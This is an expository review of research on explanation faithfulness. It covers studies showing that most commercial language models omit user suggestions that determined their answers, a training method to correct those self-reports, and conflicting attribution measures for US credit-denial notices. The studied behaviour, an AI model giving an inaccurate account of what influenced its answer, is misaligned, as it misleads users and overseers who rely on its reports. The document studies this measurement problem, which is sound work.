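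The labels can be wrong for a single answer. If a model answers X a quarter of the time with or without the suggestion, the suggestion has no effect, but whenever the model answers X, the rule still has a 74% chance of labelling the suggestion influential. Such errors seem to be rare in practice. For some questions, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers with the suggestion and eight without. In over 90% of the cases labelled influential, the suggestion had made X more common by at least 50 percentage points.

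Removal also has the limit that the OR function showed. If a user and a retrieved passage supply the same wrong answer, and either is enough to sway the model, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. Neither then counts as influential, and "none" would be the correct statement by this test. The experiments avoid this because their prompts contain either one piece of information or several that conflict.

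### What eleven commercial models reported

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a correct and a wrong suggestion.

| Model | Omissions (%) | False attributions (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 80 | 9 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29 | 65 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 3 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 23 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83 | 4 | 0.56 |
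| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 7 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 1 | 0.53 |

When stating what influenced their answer, nine of the eleven models usually left out a suggestion that had determined it. GPT-5 mini omitted such suggestions least often, but it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion made no difference as when it determined the answer. The models also rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in the reply.

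Most of these models were seldom influenced. Claude Opus 5.5 was influenced in only 126 of about 3,400 replies, so a line that always read "none" would have been right about 96% of the time. A user who checked a few replies would probably conclude that the line was reliable.

How often a model omits an influence can depend on where the influence comes from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named user suggestions in only 8% of the cases where they influenced its answer, but it named an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 92% of such cases. GPT-5 never named the key, though the key influenced its answer in only eight cases.

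### Training on the model's own counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues propose a training method, CREDIT, that starts from a model's own replies. They label each piece of information as influential or not, using the same four runs without that information, and rewrite only the last line of the reply to match the label. Then they fine-tune the model on the corrected replies. No person has to judge what influenced the model. The table shows error rates for user suggestions on 105 test questions. The last two models in it are small open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

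| Model | Omissions before (%) | Omissions after (%) | False attributions before (%) | False attributions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 6 | 21 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 | 19 | 19 | 12 |

On the larger set of 1,708 questions, the first three still omitted 25% to 32% of influential suggestions after training. Most of the commercial models omitted a much larger share, although they had not been trained for this task.

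The controls suggest that the improvement came from the labels. When trained on shuffled labels, Qwen3-8B learned the format, but its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that had changed its answer. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

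The overall scores overstate how good the trained models are, because a trivial rule also scores well. The rule names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it, which requires no knowledge of the model. When the suggestion is wrong, the rule is nearly always right, because a model seldom reaches the same wrong answer independently. On the larger set, the rule scored 0.87 for the DeepSeek-Qwen model, while CREDIT scored 0.80.

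The statement is most useful when the answer agrees with the suggestion and the user can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without it. The rule scores exactly 0.50 on those cases. CREDIT scored between 0.69 and 0.82 for the three main models, so it adds information, but a user would still see many errors.

In most of the remaining false attributions, the model credits a suggestion that matches its answer but did not change it. Asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, 32, and said it would not have done so without the suggestion. But it also answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion. The opposite error occurred when a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in "Dallas". The model adopted this wrong answer and reported relying on nothing, although it answered "Bobby Ewing" every time without the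 suggestion.

What the model learns depends on which sources its training covers. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Training on four kinds of source fixed this. The improvement carried over partly to some new kinds of source, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt, and the trained model failed to name 72% of influential notes. With a more neutrally worded note, it almost always adopted a wrong answer from the note but named the note in only 2% of influential cases.

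A model can accurately report whether a suggestion influenced its answer without having any insight into its own processing. The question and the suggested answer alone predict influence fairly well, for instance because suggestions are more likely to sway answers to obscure questions. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the statements became more accurate. They also report that a single extra run without the suggestion recovers their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although that figure is optimistic because the extra run was one of the four used to determine the label. Users who can ask the question again in a new conversation, without the suggestion, will usually learn more from doing so than from the model's statement at the end of its reply.

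### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

The case for trusting what models report comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

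NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. They measured the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that explanations achieve. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the NSG is one third. Explanations helped on average for every model, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for diabetes diagnosis (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents (6%).

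Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8% to 8.8% of cases for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models reported, 12.9% for the small Gemma 3 1B and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. An observer who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

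These results are compatible with the omissions Zhou and colleagues found. A model can describe how it weighs age and chest pain well enough to help a predictor, and still not mention a user's hint. Mayne and colleagues consider tests with misleading hints unsuitable for the newest models, which are misled by them less and less often. The low rates of influence in the quiz experiment partly support this, but each commercial model still had at least 126 cases of influence.

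An explanation can help predict a model's answers without being faithful. If a model uses waist size but its explanation names weight, the explanation may still predict the answers well because the two are correlated. Mayne and colleagues chose real records to avoid giving the models unnatural inputs, so their measure, like AXE, can't reliably distinguish the feature a model used from one correlated with it. A faithful explanation can also score zero if the predictor could already guess the answer without it.

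In a control experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes kept 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require access to the model. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, which was statistically clear in all five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the gap measures such knowledge better than the full gain of 11% to 37% does.

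Predictability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It is still worth measuring, since many people want explanations so they can predict what a model will do next. However, a related measure scored almost zero in Zaman and Srivastava's tests, probably because of ties.

### When the answer is wrong

People often use an explanation to decide whether to believe an answer, and a convincing one can mislead them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who could not check a language model's answers to judge whether they were correct. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation. The model's reasoning, summaries of that reasoning, and explanations written after the answer could all make wrong answers harder to spot.

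In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar influence on common-sense questions, which people can mostly answer without a model's help. They collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to multiple-choice questions were. Average ratings rose when people read a model's argument for an answer and fell when they read one against it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study as showing that people find explanations of wrong answers persuasive. The average shift supports the broader claim that such arguments change people's minds, but it doesn't by itself show how large the effect is for wrong answers.

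More faithful explanations would not remove this danger, because a model can accurately report the reasoning behind a wrong answer and still convince the reader that the answer is right. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take the line "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the answer came from the model's own knowledge, though they have not tested how people respond to it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, not as a report of how it reached the answer. The experiment by Palod and colleagues offers some support for this. People who saw the merits and weaknesses of an answer together placed the least trust in wrong answers and still accurately judged which answers were correct.

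## Credit denial notices and conflicting measures of faithfulness

A lender in the United States that denies a loan application must tell the applicant its actual reasons, whereas a person who asks a language model to explain itself can treat the reply as an argument to weigh. Lenders that use complex models need a method for picking those reasons, and they and their regulators need a way to check the result. Several methods and checks exist, but they often conflict.

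### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor that refuses or revokes credit to give the applicant a statement of the specific reasons, or at least say how to get one (U.S. Code, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega use these notices as the test case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They find two purposes in the history of the law. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so they can improve their position or correct errors in their records.

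Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds the details. The regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement has to be specific and give the principal reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The official comments add several conditions:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
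- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The comments describe two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons but don't require any particular method. Both assume that an applicant gets separate points for each factor. The first picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who narrowly passed. The second uses the average for all applicants.

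The regulation accepts both of these methods, but they can produce different reasons for denying the same person. In the loan example at the start, the applicant lost most of the points to debt when compared with the average applicant, but to income when compared with recently approved applicants. If those approved applicants had only just passed, the first method would list income first on the notice and the second would list debt first.

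### What happened to the guidance on algorithms

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Its 2023 circular dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample notice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that lenders using artificial intelligence often can't rely on that checklist. JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* quotes the circular's example of an algorithm that rejects someone because of their profession. In that case, a notice that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law.

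On 12 May 2025 the CFPB announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that both circulars were among them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), adds that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents.

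The duty still applies, because the circulars only interpreted the statute and the regulation, and neither exempts complex models. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The main change removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if they were unintended. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices, and the online version of the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contained the accuracy requirement in August 2026. A lawsuit against the amended rule was still pending that month, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), but it is unlikely to affect a duty that the amendments did not change.

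### How one bank proposed to pick the reasons

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for these notices in 2022, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues chose it because it came from industry. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
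2. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an applicant whom the lender would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the move from the reference to the applicant. The output is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

These are baseline Shapley values, or B-Shap, which use a single reference profile instead of Kernel SHAP's background sample. Like marginal sampling, B-Shap gives zero to a factor that the model ignores. This fits the rule that reasons may relate only to factors actually scored. Conditional sampling could violate that rule.

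B-Shap can still leave out the factor an applicant would most like to know about. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | B-Shap | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects it alone |
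|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose the applicant missed the cut-off by 3.5. Correcting either named factor alone would not secure the loan, but correcting either unnamed factor would. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit file, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

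### Measures that reverse each other

A bank can use many measures to check whether its notices are faithful, and the notice that scores best on one may not score best on another. Suppose a model's score for refusing an applicant is 0.6 if the applicant has a bankruptcy (x₁), an unpaid default (x₂) or both, plus 0.3 if they have a run of recent inquiries (x₃). An applicant with all three gets a score of 0.9, and the notice has room for only one reason.

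The sufficiency gap is how far the score falls when only the named reason remains, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when that reason is removed.

| Reason named | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| x₃ | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The bankruptcy ranks above the inquiries on sufficiency because it accounts for most of the score by itself. It ranks below them on comprehensiveness because the default can replace the bankruptcy when it is removed, while nothing can replace the inquiries.

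Both measures are based on the score, but the law requires the lender to give reasons for the refusal. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, the inquiries didn't matter, because the lender would have refused the applicant without them and approved the applicant on them alone. With the same values in the table but a cut-off of 0.7, removing the inquiries lowers the score to 0.6 and the applicant gets the loan.

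A third measure, infidelity, applies to a full set of attribution scores. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Draw a random perturbation I, subtract it from the input x, and use the attributions φᵢ to predict how far the output f will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[(Σ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect. In the example, the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), while the removal scores, which measure the effect of removing one feature at a time, are (0, 0, 0.3). If each perturbation removes one feature chosen at random, the removal scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. If the perturbation always removes all three features, the Shapley values sum to 0.9, which matches the actual fall and gives an infidelity of 0, while the removal scores sum to 0.3 and have an infidelity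 of 0.36. Two people who both use infidelity can therefore rank the two explanations in opposite orders if they choose different perturbations.

Shanklin and colleagues also give an example in which all three measures disagree. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all of them are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature it is. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation names its two highest-scoring features.

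| Attribution scores | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet the two features it names produce an output of only 1 by themselves. The model's output never falls when a feature is added, so the example doesn't depend on strange model behaviour.

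### How often methods and measures disagree

Examples like these show that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. The best evidence on how often attribution methods disagree comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

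The data scientists mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs, so Krishna and colleagues built measures of agreement from these. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations a and b have in common:

|topₖ(a) ∩ topₖ(b)| / k

They compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On a model that classifies news articles, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the positions in their rankings of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels,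 had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the reported agreement means little because the defendants' records had only seven features. Any two lists of five of those features must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Two random lists would average 0.71.

Some of the disagreement is also less worrying than it looks. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Only the second pair uses an input multiplier, so their results should differ.

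That doesn't help a practitioner who has no rule for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

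*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes removing the disagreement between explanation methods by training the model so that the methods agree. The developer controls how much disagreement remains. If training makes the model simpler, the methods have less to disagree about. But, as with DeepFaith's high scores, agreement that comes from training is not independent evidence.

Measures of faithfulness also disagree outside constructed examples. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to evaluate measures for saliency maps, and found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper by Barr and colleagues, compares measures on tabular classification problems and finds that they disagree too. The two tests that Hooker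 and colleagues ran on bird photographs also conflicted.

### Three choices inside every measure

Results like these have led some researchers to doubt whether faithfulness is a sensible goal at all, at least for some kinds of model. Shanklin and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They argue that the general requirement, that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour, is incomplete, and that each measure completes it with three choices:

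- The comparisons: which altered inputs to run through the model.
- The assessment: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation: how to combine the results into one number.

They rewrite eight existing measures in these terms, including the following five.

| Measure | Comparisons | What counts as a good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls | None needed |
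| Sufficiency | Only the named features | The score stays high | None needed |
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The attributions predict the fall | Average |
| Region perturbation (Samek and colleagues) | More and more of the top regions altered | The score falls | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger falls go with larger total attributions | Correlation |

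Comprehensiveness and region perturbation share an assessment and differ only in their comparisons. Sufficiency differs from them in both because it tests a different claim. A list of reasons can mean "the decision depended on these" or "these were enough for the decision", and readers can't tell which from the list alone. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which measure is correct before specifying the explanation's claim.

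This is convincing for the measures in the table. The evidence is weaker for the broader idea that researchers share one concept of faithfulness and differ only in the details. The framework covers only measures that judge a fixed model by its outputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. It would also exclude a test of whether the explanation matches the model's internal computation, and people who want such a test may well disagree about the concept itself. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they cover.

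They also work backwards from the Wells Fargo procedure to a measure that would rank notices in the same order. They draw random groups of factors, using the same weights as Kernel SHAP, and replace each group with the reference values. For each group, they record how far the log-odds fall and what share of the notice's reasons the group contains. The faithfulness of the notice is the correlation between the two. In the example with four factors, a notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries has a correlation of 0.69, and one that names the credit history and the utilisation has a correlation of 0.43.

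The measure was designed to reproduce the procedure's own choice, so that choice always gets the top score. This score is not evidence for the procedure, much as GRAIL's success under its own removal rule proved little. Shanklin and colleagues instead use the measure to find out which assumptions the bank would have to defend.

### What credit law settles

They examine two of those assumptions, both about the comparisons. One is the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused the application, so the reference should represent what approval required. The first method in the official comments compares the applicant with people who just passed. Applicants who want to qualify next time also need to know how they fell short of the cut-off, rather than of an ideal customer. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the cut-off. Nair and colleagues allow such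 a reference, but their example uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

In the loan formula, the choice of comparison changes which reasons a denial notice gives. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant loses 50 points to income, 30 to debt and 4 to history, so a notice with two reasons would name income and debt. Suppose the strong profile has an income of 60, debt of 15 and a history of 14. Compared with that profile, the applicant loses 40 points to income, 90 to debt and 44 to history. The notice would then name debt and history, although the applicant's history is only one year shorter than that of applicants who just passed.

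There are good reasons to use the closer reference, but the law does not require it. The second method in the comments compares the applicant with everyone who applied, whether or not they passed.

The other assumption is that factors which act together should split the credit for their joint effect, on the argument that this avoids counting the same effect twice. That argument supports B-Shap if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. But a notice doesn't state shares, and it is meant to help applicants correct errors, which favours the factors that would make the most difference if they changed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law leaves this open.

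Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time would not work either. Under the earlier rule that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid default, an applicant with both would still be refused after correcting either one, so both factors would score zero. A notice based on these scores would omit both reasons, but the CFPB's comments say that a lender who refuses credit because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that specific factor.

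A longer notice would remove some of the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues fix the number of reasons, but the regulation doesn't, so a notice could list all four factors in the B-Shap example and omit nothing. This won't help when a model has dozens of factors.

The result also depends on how features are grouped, which Shanklin and colleagues take as given. If the bank merged credit history and utilisation into one factor, that factor would get the full 4 and move to the top of the notice. A broad group can also obscure the reason with a vague name, as in the withdrawn circular's example, where a profession was reported as "insufficient projected income". The regulation still limits this by requiring specific reasons. Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and the aggregation for later work, so the law currently helps with only part of one of the three choices.

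### Lenders that choose their own method

In 2022 Bordt and colleagues argued that explanations added after the fact fail in adversarial settings, where whoever supplies the explanation can choose a method that gives convenient reasons. The loan example supports this argument. A lender can list income or debt first by changing the reference, and can include or omit utilisation by changing the groups. It can defend each choice, and it doesn't need to tamper with the model the way Slack and colleagues did to hide a model's use of race.

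A lender that would rather not mention a particular factor has a good chance of finding a method that omits it. Suppose the factor has an 80% chance of appearing on the notice under each of five reasonable methods. If the methods were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one left the factor out. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the lender can also vary the reference and the groups.

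The regulation forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason. Proving a violation requires establishing which reasons were principal, and the comments don't define that for a model whose features interact. The applicant also sees only the notice and can't rerun the model. The rule is therefore a weaker answer to Bordt and colleagues than it first appears.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates an explanation should report and justify the choices behind the evaluation. This would make the lender's choices easier to challenge, especially if the lender had to fix the reference, the groups and the treatment of interactions in advance and apply them to everyone. That requirement would stop the lender from picking a method for each applicant, but the lender could still pick one that usually keeps an awkward factor off its notices.

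A regulator with access to the model could check for this by running several reasonable attribution methods on a sample of refusals. If a factor often ranked near the top under the other methods but rarely appeared on the lender's notices, the regulator could ask the lender to explain the difference. The difference would not prove bad faith, since the methods disagree anyway.

Lenders could also use models in which the effects of the factors add up, though these may be less accurate. For a given reference, a factor's B-Shap value then equals the effect of correcting that factor, so the lender has less room to choose. The two methods in the official comments already assume such a model.
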